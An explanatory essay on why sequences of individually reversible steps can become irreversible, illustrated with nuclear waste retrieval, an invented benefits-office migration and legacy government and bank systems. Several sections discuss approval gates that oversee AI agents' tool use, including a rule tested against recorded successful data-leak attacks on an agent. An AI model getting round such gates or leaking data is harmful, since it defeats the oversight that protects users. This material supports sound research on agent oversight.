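# How Sequences of Reversible Steps Become Irreversible

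## Undoing an action and undoing a sequence: the basic ideas

A series of actions can be irreversible even though every action in it was reversible at the time. This happens slowly when nuclear waste is buried. While a gallery deep underground is open, the operator can bring a container back up without great difficulty. The operator then backfills the gallery, seals it and finally closes the whole site, and each stage makes the container harder and more expensive to recover.

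A *reversible step* is an action that someone could undo, within stated limits of cost and time, in the situation just after taking it. The timing matters because other people keep acting and the situation changes. The *reversal cost* is the money, time, effort or harm that undoing takes. The *trajectory* is the series of actions and situations that actually occurs, including other people's actions.

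### Restoration and compensation

Undoing an action can mean *restoration*, which returns everything the action affected to exactly its earlier state. It can also mean *compensation*, which makes up for the action's effects without restoring that state, as a refund does.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) classifies the actions of AI agents, programs in which a language model operates software tools on its own, and sets three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever undoes the action must already have the authority to write that state back without another person's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state, so a public message that somebody has read fails the test even if its author deletes it. In one experiment, Waghmare and Sufi created a table with automatically numbered rows in a small database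 and then deleted it. The database kept an empty internal table that had not been there before. Hardly anyone would mind, but strictly speaking this is compensation, in which the owner accepts a small, known difference from the earlier state.

Whether a replacement restores anything depends on why people valued the original. Pols and Romijn (2017), in *Evaluating irreversible social harms*, give the example of broken escargot tongs, which a new pair can replace because it does the same job. A community that loses its ancestral graves may not accept a new burial ground as a replacement, because it valued the graves for themselves. Compensation need not replace what was lost at all. Pols and Romijn (2013), in *Irreversible Social Change*, note that a loaf of bread may compensate someone for a lost glass of water, though it is no substitute for water.

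Restoring an earlier state can also erase later work. Waghmare and Sufi had a software agent edit a file and a second writer change another paragraph, then put back the copy saved before the agent's edit. This restored the original text but erased the second writer's change in all four variants of the test. A method that merged the versions kept the later work, but it stopped without undoing anything when both writers had changed the same line. Waghmare and Sufi also tested an undo command in Git, the software programmers use to record successive versions of their code. The command reverses the latest recorded change, so it worked right after the agent's change. Once a colleague had recorded another change, the command reversed the colleague's change and left the agent's in place. These were small tests on prepared files, so they show that this can happen but not how often.

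### Possible in principle, never done in practice

Buried nuclear waste is always technically recoverable. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Reversibility of Decisions and Retrievability of Waste* (2011) holds that people could still dig it out long after oversight of the site has ended and the containers may have failed, although this would be a major engineering project. Countries that plan for retrieval assume that a future society will be able and willing to do it, but they do not promise that it will be easy.

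Either half of that assumption can fail. A society might have the machines to retrieve the waste but decide against it, or want the waste out but lack the money. Retrieving it at a late stage would expose people to radiation, might require new buildings to hold and treat the recovered waste, and would need the same public scrutiny and the same kind of permits as the original burial.

A change is technically irreversible if no method of reversing it exists. It is *de facto irreversible* if reversal is technically possible but will not happen because people no longer have the means, knowledge or will to do it. Checking only whether a method exists will miss these cases.

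### What a claim of reversibility has to state

The word "irreversible" can apply to everything or to nothing, depending on how it is read. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein observes that any loss is in a sense irreversible because time runs one way. Pols and Romijn contrast this with the opposite reading, that people with unlimited time, energy and resources could in principle undo the effects of any change.

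Their way out is to make reversibility relative to somebody. A new law may be irreversible for the person who has to live under it and quite reversible for the government that passed it. In Tanzania the government handed foreign investors leases on land for 99 years. The country may outlast such a lease, but the smallholders who farmed the land will not. In the 2013 paper Pols and Romijn call a change irreversible for a party if three things hold: its effects will probably last for that party's lifetime or longer, the party has no means of undoing them and cannot acquire any, and the effects include the loss of something the party has reason to think irreplaceable. (Creating something that has no equivalent also counts, and nuclear waste is one of their examples.)

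So to make a usable claim of reversibility, one has to specify who would restore what, at what cost and by when. One also has to specify a *baseline*, the situation with which one compares the outcome to measure change or loss.

Researchers often call environmental changes reversible or irreversible without defining the terms. In *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024) read 996 articles in full and found 91, published between 1997 and 2023, in which one of the two concepts played a substantive part. Of these 91, 74.7% gave no definition. More of them specified a scale. The area was stated or implied in 87.9%, and 54.9% gave a time in decades, centuries or millennia, while 18.7% left the time unclear or omitted it. Buhr and colleagues allow that specialists may share an unwritten definition. But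 land managers and ministers also read these papers, and a manager who reads "reversible" is likely to think of years or decades when the researcher meant centuries.

Whether a change counts as irreversible can depend on the definition. Buhr and colleagues reproduce two definitions from the glossaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. In its fifth assessment, the panel called a changed state irreversible if natural recovery takes substantially longer than the change itself took. In its sixth, it required recovery to take substantially longer than "the time scale of interest". If a lake deteriorates in five years and needs fifty to recover, the change is irreversible under the older definition but reversible under the newer one for somebody who plans over a century.

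Ecologists use the word *hysteresis* for a case in between, in which a system does not return along the same path when the pressure that changed it is removed. The lake might stay murky after farmers cut their fertiliser to its former level, and clear only when they cut it much further.

How costly a harm is to reverse also depends on who has to reverse it, and this can change even when the damage doesn't. Pols and Romijn note that a community that suffers a lasting financial loss has less to spend on other repairs, so the loss may leave it unable to reverse a separate harm that it could have reversed a year earlier.

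### The step check

A *step check* is a test that approves each action if that action alone can be undone and stops it if not. People in very different jobs use some form of it.

In its shareholder letter for 2024, the retailer Amazon describes a "two-way door" as a decision you can reverse with few or no consequences, so staff can make it "quickly and locally". Amazon considers the vast majority of decisions two-way, and makes one-way decisions more slowly and methodically. *Jeff, what does Day 2 look like?*, an earlier letter by its founder, Jeff Bezos, recommends a "light-weight process" for reversible decisions.

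Nuclear regulators work in stages. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Reversibility of Decisions and Retrievability of Radioactive Waste* (2015), an operator in the United States needs a licence amendment for any condition that would substantially affect the retrievability of waste before closure. A regulator may also require a safe position to return to if something goes wrong. The regulator checks more than the next step, because it also reviews whether the operator kept to the previous licence and can send the operator back a stage. But each time the regulator lets the operator go on, it reaffirms the earlier decisions and makes later ones easier to justify.

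For AI agents, the step check is an approval gate between the agent and its tools. A simple version is a written instruction. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for developers using its Claude models, includes sample wording that encourages the agent to take local, reversible actions, such as editing files or running tests, and tells it to ask the user before doing anything hard to reverse, destructive or likely to affect shared systems.

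Waghmare and Sufi use a list instead of an instruction, sorting 536 tools into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. By default, their gate refers the last three classes to a person and leaves the first two to existing permissions. The sorting is open to dispute. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings with an AI's help, only 75 matched the list exactly, and most of the others came out higher.

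In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a gate that searches for an undo sequence before each call that would change something. It scores the sequence it finds from 0 to 1, based on the weakest step, and blocks the call if the score is below 0.80. An exact inverse keeps the full weight that a human author gave it. A compensating step loses part of its weight for whatever it cannot restore, such as a cancellation fee, and an irreversible step scores 0. They tested the gate with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The average task score rose in eight of the eighteen combinations of model and company, but in the shop it fell for five of the six models. Task scores do not measure how much harm the gate prevented, but they suggest that a strict gate can interfere with useful work.

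People still like step checks because they take little effort. A reversible action needs no committee or long report. The person about to act usually knows what undoing the action would involve, and nobody has to consult other departments. The checker also looks only at the current situation and doesn't have to predict what anyone will do later.

Human attention also matters when AI agents ask for approval. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the risk of "approval fatigue", in which users who see too many requests click "approve" by reflex. Sorting actions by reversibility and possible damage limits requests to the cases that need them.

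*Revisable by Design* (2026) classes an agent's action as irreversible if no compensation exists or if its cost is prohibitive. It uses such classes to calculate a "reversibility ratio" for a whole task before the agent starts. This convenient approach assumes that an action stays in its class whatever happens afterwards. In the Git test, however, the usual undo command no longer worked as intended once a colleague had recorded another change.

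### A benefits office changes its computer system

An invented case will make the difficulty concrete. A city benefits office replaces its old computer system in six steps, one a week.

| Day | What the office does | How it would undo the step straight away |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Copies its records to the new system | Delete the copies |
| 7 | Runs both systems side by side | Switch off the new one |
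| 14 | Sends new cases only to the new system | Send new cases to the old one again |
| 21 | Lets the tax office connect to the new system | Disconnect the tax office |
| 28 | Moves the old system's staff to other work | Move them back |
| 35 | Lets the old system's licence lapse | Renew the licence |

Before each step, a manager asks how much work it would take to reverse it. Each time, when the office takes the step, it can undo it within 30 days with 4 staff-days of work. A staff-day is one person's work for one day. The office's limit is 5 staff-days per step, so every step passes.

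Now suppose that on day 35 the new system turns out to miscalculate payments, and the director wants to return to the situation of day 0. The manager has approved six steps without ever asking whether the office could do this, or how many staff-days it would take. A *plan-level check* means asking, before the first step, whether the office could return from the situation after the whole plan to the situation before it.

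Economists and political scientists have names for some of the ways in which the answer can turn out to be no. *Path dependence* means that the long-run outcome depends on the order and accidents of earlier events. *Lock-in* is a condition in which leaving an arrangement costs so much, or needs so much coordination, that it persists even if people would prefer an alternative. A *ratchet* is a process that moves more easily in one direction than back. These words describe patterns, and several different mechanisms can produce them:

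- Other people build on a new arrangement, and undoing it would then break what they have built.
- People lose skills that they no longer use, and unwritten knowledge leaves with those who had it.
- People who have already put money or effort into a course of action tend to stay with it, even when stopping would be cheaper.
- Some technologies become cheaper or more useful as more people adopt them, so that a single user loses by leaving.
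- A law or programme can create groups who benefit from it and will defend it.
- Many people, each making a small decision, can together bring about a large result that none of them chose.
- An opponent can make gains that are each too small to fight over and that add up to a changed position.
- Facts that gave little away when someone disclosed them one at a time can reveal a great deal once somebody combines them.

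## Why steps that can each be undone may form a sequence that cannot

Checking that each step can be undone is sometimes enough to show that the whole sequence can be undone. If a writer adds six sentences to a document that nobody else has open, and the software can always undo the latest change, pressing undo six times brings back the original text.

### When undoing each step undoes the whole plan

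A plan of n steps starts in situation s₀ and reaches situation sᵢ after step i. A *reverse plan* for step i is a series of actions that leads from sᵢ back to sᵢ₋₁. Suppose that every step i has a reverse plan Rᵢ, with cost cᵢ.

Carrying out the reverse plans in the order Rₙ, Rₙ₋₁, …, R₁ leads from sₙ back to s₀, because each plan ends in the situation where the next one works. This return has cost c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, so the minimum cost of returning is at most that sum.

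*On Reasonable and Forced Goal Orderings* (2011) gives the same proof for automated planning, the branch of computer science in which a program searches for a series of actions that leads to a goal. In *Plan Reversals for Recovery in Execution Monitoring*, Eiter, Erdem and Faber use the idea to rescue a plan that has gone wrong. Their program works from the latest action to the earliest. For each action, it searches a library for a reverse plan whose conditions hold in the situation reached so far, and it gives up if it finds none. In a later paper, *Undoing the effects of action sequences* (2008), they ask more generally which sequences an agent can undo and which are "committed choices".

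Undoing a whole sequence takes at most as many actions as undoing its steps one by one, and it can take fewer. In one example from Eiter and colleagues, an agent throws a toy block, carries it somewhere, throws it again and carries it somewhere else. Undoing these moves one by one takes four actions, but the agent can just carry the block back to where it started.

Checking steps one at a time can be too strict as well as too lenient, because a sequence may have a good enough reverse plan even when its individual actions do not. A driver going round a city block of one-way streets who has driven one side must drive the other three to get back to the starting corner, but after all four sides the driver is already there. If a check allowed at most two sides of driving to reverse each step, it would stop the trip at the first side, even though undoing the whole trip takes no driving.

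The proof needs all of the following:

- Each reverse plan restores the earlier situation exactly.
- It still works when its turn comes, however late that is.
- Nobody else changes anything in the meantime.
- It never fails.
- Someone has kept whatever record of the earlier situation it requires.
- There is enough money and labour for the full sum.
- Somebody is willing to do the work.

### The benefits office tries to go back

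The benefits office could undo each of its six weekly steps within 30 days with 4 staff-days of work, under the limit of 5. On day 35, the director wants to return to day 0. The table shows what a full return would have involved after each step, assuming that the office undoes the steps one at a time, every day is a working day and each reversal has a 0.97 chance of success.

| Steps taken | Day | Staff-days to return to day 0 | One person working alone would finish on | Chance that every reversal succeeds |
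|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | Day 4 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 7 | 8 | Day 15 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 14 | 12 | Day 26 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 21 | 16 | Day 37 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 28 | 20 | Day 48 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 35 | 24 | Day 59 | 0.83 |

Reversing six steps at 4 staff-days each takes 24 staff-days, and the manager never approved a total that large. A limit of 5 staff-days per step guarantees only that n steps take at most 5n to undo, so the guarantee weakens with every step. To ensure that all six could be undone within 5 staff-days, the manager would have had to limit the average step to about 0.8. The office might find a shortcut, as the agent with the block did, but nobody has looked for one.

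Deadlines can also prevent a full reversal. The office can undo the copying of the records only until day 30, five days before it lets the old licence lapse. On day 35 the other five windows are still open, so the office can go back as far as the evening of day 0. But it can't delete the copies, and every claimant's records stay on a system it no longer wants.

Having to undo the steps in reverse order makes this worse, because the oldest step has the earliest deadline but must be undone last. Suppose one person does all the work. After three steps, undoing everything takes 12 days, so this person has to start by day 18 to finish by day 30. By day 19 it is too late for a full return, but the office has taken only half its steps and no deadline has passed, so a manager who looked at each step separately would see nothing wrong.

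The time available to undo a step can also run out almost immediately. Waghmare and Sufi tested a tool that an agent uses to update a database. The tool saved the update permanently before it reported back, so a rollback, the usual command for cancelling an unfinished change, could no longer cancel it.

If each reversal has a 0.97 chance of success and the reversals succeed or fail independently, the chance that all of them work is 0.97 raised to the number of steps, which is 0.83 for six steps and 0.54 for twenty. To have a 95% chance of undoing all twenty steps, the office would need each reversal to work about 99.7% of the time.

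Real failures often have a common cause, such as one damaged backup that spoils several reversals. If all the failures occurred together, the chance of reversing all six steps would stay at 0.97, and if no two ever coincided, it would be 0.82. The figure of 0.83, which assumes independence, is therefore close to the worst case. For twenty steps the range is much wider, from 0.40 to 0.97.

If the reversal fails halfway, the office can end up worse off than it would be with either system. It might renew the old licence, move the staff back and disconnect the tax office, then find that it can't send new cases to the old system. Sometimes it can try again, but if there is no limit to the number of attempts it may need, there is no limit to the cost. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) distinguishes such cases from reversals with a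 fixed budget.

To undo the copying, the office also needs to know what the new system held beforehand. The manager would undo it by deleting the copies, which works if the new system was empty on day 0. If it already held some of the same records from an earlier trial, deleting them all would also remove records that were there before the copying. Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, call an action uniformly reversible if one fixed series of actions undoes it in every situation under consideration. Whether an action qualifies depends on which situations are considered. The proof in *On Reasonable and Forced Goal Orderings* avoids this problem by assuming that an action adds only what was absent and removes only what it required to be present.

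Whether an action can be undone can depend more on what was recorded than on the action itself. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that held unsaved text. Reopening the tab restored text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. When the page itself had saved a copy only after the first edit, and they loaded the page afresh, all three browsers showed that earlier draft.

Lastly, someone has to want to go back, and a director who has put five weeks into the new system may not.

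### Reversals that leave something behind

*Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* (2011) has an example of an inexact reversal. An agent moves from one place to another and back again, but the list of places it has visited is now longer. The paper calls an action "at least invertible" if its inverse restores everything that was true before and possibly adds something. This is usually good enough for a planning program, because extra facts of this kind can't keep it from reaching its goal.

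In an office, leftovers can do harm. Suppose that undoing a step leaves errors in 0.5% of the records, and that the manager accepts up to 1% per step. Every step passes. If the errors fall on different records, undoing all six damages 3% of them. (Small losses of privacy can add up in a similar way.)

The leftovers also weaken the proof. The manager knows that the reverse plan for the fifth step works in the situation just after that step. If undoing the sixth step leads to a slightly different situation, nobody has checked that the plan works there. It probably does if the difference is a longer list of visited places, but it may not if a file is missing.

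Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured how leftovers build up. They gave 19 language models real documents from 52 kinds of work and asked for pairs of edits, the second undoing the first. In one accounting task, the model split a ledger into files by type of expense, then merged them back into one file in date order. A model that made no mistakes would return the original document every time. The test ran through ten round trips, and a program scored how much of the original content survived.

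The best model kept 96.8% after one round trip (an edit and its inverse) and 80.9% after ten. If it had lost the same share each time, it would have ended at about 72%, so the damage slowed down. Testing only one round trip can miss large differences between models. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost tied after one, at 91.5% and 91.1%, but after ten they had kept 48.3% and 64.1%.

Newer models have replaced all of these, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems. Making an edit and undoing it, ten times over, is also not quite the same as making ten edits and then undoing them all. But the test isolates the effect in question, because every edit had an inverse and the losses came only from errors in carrying out the edits.

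### Undoing an early step and keeping the later ones

People usually want to undo only part of a sequence. Suppose the payments are wrong because the office copied some dates of birth incorrectly on day 0. The director wants to redo the copying and keep everything else.

On day 0 this would have meant deleting the copies and starting over. By day 35 the new system has taken in three weeks of new cases, some for people whose records were copied, and the tax office has been using the data for two weeks. Deleting the copies now would remove records that some of the new cases refer to.

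Computer scientists have a rule for this in concurrent systems, where many processes run at the same time. As *A Modular Formalization of Reversibility for Concurrent Models and Languages* (2016) states it, an action can be undone once all the actions that depend on it have been undone. *Reversing Place Transition Nets* (2019) contrasts this looser rule with backtracking, which undoes actions in strict reverse order. According to *Transition Systems from Causal Reversible Bundle Event Structures* (2026), the rule is meant to return the system to a consistent past state after an error. Without it, the tax office could end up connected to a system with no records, a state that never occurs in the plan.

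Under this rule, the benefits office can disconnect the tax office without first moving the old system's staff back, even though the staff moved after the tax office was connected, because neither step depends on the other. But it can't usefully send the staff back to the old system until it has renewed the licence.

The rule doesn't help with the copying, because the other five steps all depend on it. The office has to undo all six steps, copy the records correctly and then repeat the other five. If repeating a step takes as much work as undoing it, the undoing takes 24 staff-days and the repeating another 20, not counting the new copying. Undoing the copying on day 0 would have taken 4. The office could instead leave the copies in place and correct them, along with every case and payment that relied on them. That may take less work, but only if the office can find them all.

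A formal model includes the dependencies, so a program can look them up. The benefits office has no such list and may not know, for instance, that the tax office has started running a nightly comparison against the new system.

### Experiments with files, Git and a database

In their file experiments, published in November 2026, Waghmare and Sufi also tested a third way of undoing an agent's edit, besides restoring the saved copy and merging the versions. This method restores the saved copy only if nobody has edited the file since. They ran every combination in the table on four short texts and got the same result each time.

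| What happened | Put back the saved copy | Put it back only if nobody has edited since | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No later edit | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| Later edit to another paragraph | Later work erased | Stopped, later work kept | Agent's edit removed, later work kept |
| Later edit to the same line | Later work erased | Stopped, later work kept | Stopped, later work kept |
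| No copy could be saved beforehand | Edit not made | Edit not made | Edit not made |

That makes 48 observations. In the 12 in the bottom row, the agent never edited anything. In 16 of the other 36, the agent's edit was gone at the end and nothing else was lost. In eight, the other writer's work was erased. In the remaining 12, the method stopped and left the agent's edit in place for somebody to sort out.

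Restoring a saved copy is the simplest method and the only one that always brought back the original text, but it was also the only one that destroyed anything. The same thing happened in a database test. The agent created a table, and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table then returned the database to its starting state but also deleted the row. Anyone who compared the database only with its starting state would count this as a perfect reversal.

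More careful methods did better on the database. Waghmare and Sufi saved the old values before an agent's update and later wrote them back only if nobody had changed the same row since. This method restored the old values when another writer had changed a different row, and left the row alone when another writer had changed it.

In the Git tests, starting a merge, which combines two lines of work, and recording its result could each be undone, but after undoing the recording, a programmer could not use Git's command for calling off the merge. That command needs markers that Git keeps only until someone records the result. When the agent in the test recorded the result, the usual undo command restored the files and the history but not the markers. The experiment did not rule out other ways to undo the merge.

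Their list of tools classed a Git commit as restorable. That was correct for an ordinary commit, which the undo command reversed completely, but wrong for a commit made during a merge. A tool that creates database tables had a more cautious label, compensable, partly because some deletions leave an empty internal table behind. Even that label doesn't cover a row that someone else adds later.

All the files and databases were artificial and were stored on the researchers' own machines. Waghmare and Sufi chose the cases to test particular claims about recovery, and the labels were drafts. The two writers in the tests always took turns, so nobody changed a file while the undo was running. Undoing would probably fail more often if several people or agents were writing at once.

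### Whether a better step check would catch this

A defender of step checks could reply that the manager did them badly, and that a complete check on day 0 would have included the new cases, the tax office's connection and the closing window among the difficulties of undoing the copying.

Two offices might both copy their records to a new system on day 0. One drops the project a week later, and the other goes on to take all six steps. On the evening of day 0 they have taken the same action and are in the same situation, so a test that looks only at the action and the situation just after it must give the same result for both. Yet the first office can go back with 4 staff-days of work, while by day 35 the second can't go back at all. To tell them apart, the manager has to ask what each office will do next and when, and what others will build on it, which is already a plan-level check even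 if the manager fills in a separate form for every step.

The manager could avoid forecasting by assuming the worst, but then hardly any step would pass, since somebody might later depend on almost anything. The review of the tool list by Waghmare and Sufi hints at this, since 30 of the 31 tools in the restorable class moved to more serious classes. The reasons for such differences included assumptions about who might see a change and whether undoing it might fail. The exact numbers mean little, because there was only one reviewer, who mostly approved an AI's suggestions.

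Looking back is more practical because it requires a record of the earlier steps but no forecast of later ones. Each week, before the next step, the manager could repeat the plan-level question of how many staff-days it would take to return to day 0 if the office took that step. With a limit of 20 staff-days for the whole return, the manager would approve five steps and stop the sixth.

Waghmare and Sufi's gate can similarly use its memory of earlier steps, but to prevent leaks rather than to preserve a way to undo steps. Once an agent has read data, the gate treats any later action that could send data to an unapproved destination as irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi applied this rule to recordings of one older model at work. In the 29 recordings where they could link a successful attack to a particular action, the rule would have stopped that action every time. A simpler rule that only separated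 reading from writing would have stopped it in 18. The stricter rule would also have required approval 1,904 times in 1,209 harmless recordings, nine times more than the simpler rule. It would have stopped the 11 additional actions only because it treats visiting a web page as a possible way to send data out.

Even a manager who checks every week whether the office can return to day 0 can miss a deadline. On day 28, all the windows are open and the return would take 20 staff-days, so ten people could finish it by day 30. The manager approves the fifth step. The window for deleting the copies closes on day 30, but nobody takes a step that day, so there is nothing to check. To catch the problem, the manager would have had to ask on day 28 whether the office could still return to day 0 on day 35.

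## How old software becomes hard to replace in government and banking

After five weeks, the benefits office had only one outside user to disconnect. A computer system that has run for fifty years can have hundreds, and its owner may not know who they all are. Nobody wants to bring back the paper files such a system replaced, so reversal here means moving to a better system.

### How programs come to depend on one another

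Suppose an agency installs a program that keeps a file of claims. Another department writes a program that reads the file, because this is easier than collecting the same data again. Its programmers notice that open claims have an end date of 00/00, and their code comes to rely on this, though no manual mentions it. The agency designs its forms to fit the file's 20-letter name field. A regulation starts the appeal period on the date of the agency's letter, and staff plan around Fridays because the file updates on Thursday nights. Then the people who wrote the program retire, and the agency loses whatever they knew about it but hadn't written down.

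After some years the connections might look like this, where each arrow points to a program that uses the output of the one before it:

- claims file → payments → letters to claimants
- payments → monthly accounts
- claims file → tax office's nightly comparison → fraud alerts

Removing the letters program affects nothing else here, but removing the claims file affects all five programs. If the new file leaves the end date of an open claim blank, someone has to change the payments program and the nightly comparison. If those changes alter what the two programs produce, the letters, accounts and fraud alerts have to change too. Even if their output stays the same, someone has to test all three.

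The fraud team connected its alerts to the tax office's comparison without dealing with the agency. This made the claims file harder to replace, even though no one at the agency had done anything.

If a new file reproduced every output of the old one exactly, including the odd dates, the other programs would not have to change. But its programmers would first have to find all the oddities, and the new file would still contain them.

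### The US tax service's master file

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, keeps individual taxpayers' accounts in the Individual Master File, which dates from the 1960s. Its programmers wrote it in COBOL, a business programming language of that period, and in assembly language, which is specific to one kind of machine. The Congressional Research Service's *The IRS Technology Modernization Program* (2024) cites testimony from 2004 that most of the agency's information systems depended on the file's data, directly or indirectly. The file interacts with hundreds of other applications, according to Government Executive's *IRS lacks transparent plans to leverage tech* (2026).

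The IRS expected its first replacement to cost $66 million and be ready by late 2001. It gave up in 2009, after spending about $400 million by the Congressional Research Service's count. It began a second attempt that year. By 2021 it had revised the goals for cost, schedule and scope many times, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In 2022 the IRS suspended two projects that GAO considered essential to replacing the file. In 2024 it was aiming to retire the file by fiscal year 2028.

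The agency can't stop collecting taxes while it replaces the system. Congress also keeps changing the tax code, so programmers have to update the old system while their colleagues build its successor. In Nextgov/FCW's *IRS is making headway on modernizing 1960s-era tax system, commissioner says* (2024), the former commissioner John Koskinen compared the job to fixing a plane in flight.

Dependencies only partly explain why the IRS has not finished replacing its old software. An agency with steadier funding might have finished long ago. Congress provided no money through the usual modernisation account in 2023 and 2024, and it later took back more than half of a separate $79.4 billion it had granted the IRS in 2022. The IRS also lost over 2,600 IT employees in 2025, 31% of its IT workforce.

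The IRS has made progress by translating the old code into Java, a modern language. The *FY 2027 Internal Revenue Service Capital Investment Plan* reports that a converted processing engine has carried out two critical runs since mid-2025, but the IRS still has more assembly code to translate. Meanwhile, the agency is developing software that processes accounts in real time instead of in batches. This software uses the new engine, according to *Progress of Information Technology Modernization Efforts for Calendar Year 2024* (2025), a report by TIGTA, the inspector general who audits the IRS. Other software is therefore coming to depend on the new engine before the old file is gone.

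Putting a new system into service doesn't remove the old ones. The IRS has more than 60 systems for managing cases and set up a programme to consolidate them in 2015. TIGTA's *Although Enterprise Case Management Modernization Has Begun* (2025) reports that the IRS had not decommissioned any of them by September 2025. The agency's later investment plan lists the retirement of one system, Entellitrak.

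### Old systems elsewhere in government

For *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (2025), GAO asked 24 federal agencies for the three systems they most needed to modernise. It scored the 69 systems they named and picked the worst 11. These were between 23 and 60 years old and together cost about $754 million a year to run. Eight used outdated programming languages, and seven had known security weaknesses that the agencies could not fix without modernising.

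The systems often ran on much newer hardware. The oldest system, which manages defence contracts, was 60 years old, but its oldest hardware was 2. A 51-year-old tax system ran on six-month-old hardware. Agencies can evidently replace a computer as long as the new one runs the same programs, but they have trouble replacing the programs themselves.

GAO had made a similar list of ten systems in 2019, and by February 2025 the agencies had finished modernising three. The Social Security Administration's system, 45 years old in 2019, needed at least two more years. The Department of Health and Human Services expected to finish its modernisation in 2035. GAO picked the worst systems, so their progress is a poor guide to the average system. But agencies had also finished only 28 of the 65 modernisations on a longer list from 2019.

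GAO considers a plan complete if it has milestones, a description of the work and a decision about what happens to the old system. Only three of the eleven systems had a complete plan, and the defence contract system had no plan at all.

British police still use a national computer introduced in 1974, according to the National Audit Office's *Digital transformation in government* (2023). The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *State of digital government review* (2025) found that most public bodies had no comprehensive register of their old systems or measure of the risk. Without a register, a body can't draw even the small diagram above. A quarter of the organisations that answered the review's survey had suffered critical outages in 2024, though old software may not have caused all of them.

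Nearly a quarter of the 319 systems that the UK's central government had assessed carried the highest risk rating, according to research by the think tank Re:State described in TechRadar's *One in four UK government computer systems are running on outdated technology*. City AM's *Taxpayers on the hook over ‘dangerously outdated’ government IT systems*, citing the government's review, reports that 28% of the high-risk systems had no money set aside to repair them.

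### Two banks that changed systems

A bank's core system records accounts and balances. Cards, branches, payments and regulatory reports all rely on it. Commonwealth Bank of Australia began replacing its core system in 2008 with a budget of A$580 million. The bank moved its accounts one type at a time and finished about five years later, at a cost of more than A$1 billion. The new system worked, and customers could see payments in their accounts immediately instead of the next day.

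In April 2018, the British bank TSB moved most of its customers to a new computer system in a single weekend. It had been renting its old system from its former owner, Lloyds. A subsidiary of its new owner, the Spanish bank Sabadell, built the replacement. The data arrived intact, but the new system failed immediately. Every branch and a large share of the 5.2 million customers had problems, and TSB did not get back to normal until December.

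In December 2022 the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB £48.65 million. They found that it had failed to organise and control the migration properly and to manage the risks of relying on its supplier. TSB had also paid customers £32.7 million in compensation. Returning to the old system would not have been simple, because customers had started making payments on the new one and TSB would have had to transfer those payments back.

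Moving customers in stages limits how many a failure can affect and leaves time to fix problems before the next group moves. But the two banks differed in many other ways, and the staged project still cost nearly twice its budget.

### When keeping the old system makes sense

A fifty-year-old program has already encountered most of the unusual cases that will be new to its replacement. The IRS reports that its infrastructure, which still includes mainframes, caused no outages for three tax filing seasons in a row.

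Replacements can go wrong even with plenty of time. The US Department of Veterans Affairs has tried four times since 2001 to modernise its health records, and it abandoned the first three attempts. In the fourth, it installed a new system at five medical centres, then paused the rollout in 2023 because staff and patients reported that the system did not meet expectations. The US Government Accountability Office found that users at those centres were still generally dissatisfied in 2025.

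The savings can also come slowly. A federal fund had invested about $1.03 billion in 68 modernisation projects by June 2025, and GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026) found that 11 of them had saved a total of $13.5 million. Agencies expect much larger savings later, and some projects aim to improve security or service instead of saving money.

An old system isn't by itself evidence of lock-in, because the agency may have compared it with the alternatives and preferred to keep it. Such an agency should still consider the effects of waiting. Other offices will connect more programs to the system, fewer people will know the old programming languages, and the security weaknesses in seven of the eleven systems GAO reviewed will remain.

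### What AI translation changes

Language models can translate COBOL and assembly code into modern languages. In 2025 the IRS paused its modernisation work to review its strategy. Its leaders wanted to rely more on AI to convert old code and set a goal of finishing most of the modernisation within two years.

Government Executive reported in April 2026 that, more than a year later, the IRS had still not given GAO details of the new plan. An IRS IT employee complained that managers expected AI to convert systems "super quickly" when staff did not yet have the right tools. Coding models have improved since then, so the complaint about tools may be out of date, but the agency may still be short of people. GAO warned in 2026 that staff cuts and the lack of a plan to fill gaps in AI skills made the agency's AI projects more likely to fail.

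The IRS's investment plan says AI tools improved the performance of Java code for one stage of processing. The plan gives no figure for time or money saved, and the claim comes from the agency itself, not an auditor. It does not show that AI can replace the master file, or even translate a whole system of that size.

An invented budget shows why cheap translation might not make replacement cheap. Suppose that replacing the claims file takes 1,000 staff-days:

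| Work | Without AI | AI does 90% of the rewriting | AI also halves the work on other programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the code | 300 | 30 | 30 |
| Finding and changing the programs that depend on it | 400 | 400 | 200 |
| Testing and switching over | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Total staff-days | 1,000 | 730 | 530 |

Cutting the rewriting by 90% saves only 27% of the total. To save much more, AI also has to help with the dependencies. It plausibly can, since a model can search old code for every place that reads the claims file. But it can't search another agency's code unless that agency shares it, and it can't shorten a tax year during which both systems have to run side by side. A real budget might have quite different proportions, and AI would save more if rewriting were a larger share.

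Translating an old program faithfully into a new language keeps its formats and oddities, because other programs still depend on them. The translation is valuable if nobody can read the old language, but whoever replaces the program next will have to deal with the same connections to other programs.

AI can also make it easier to keep old software. Former Treasury official Michael Faulkender argued in the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS IT overhaul set to finish by 2028, former official says* that AI can work in old programming languages even if people no longer can, so the government need not update code that works. That would ease the shortage of programmers. But it would leave the existing dependencies in place, and would add a dependency on AI if an agency could no longer maintain its system without it.

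### Chinese AI models in American products

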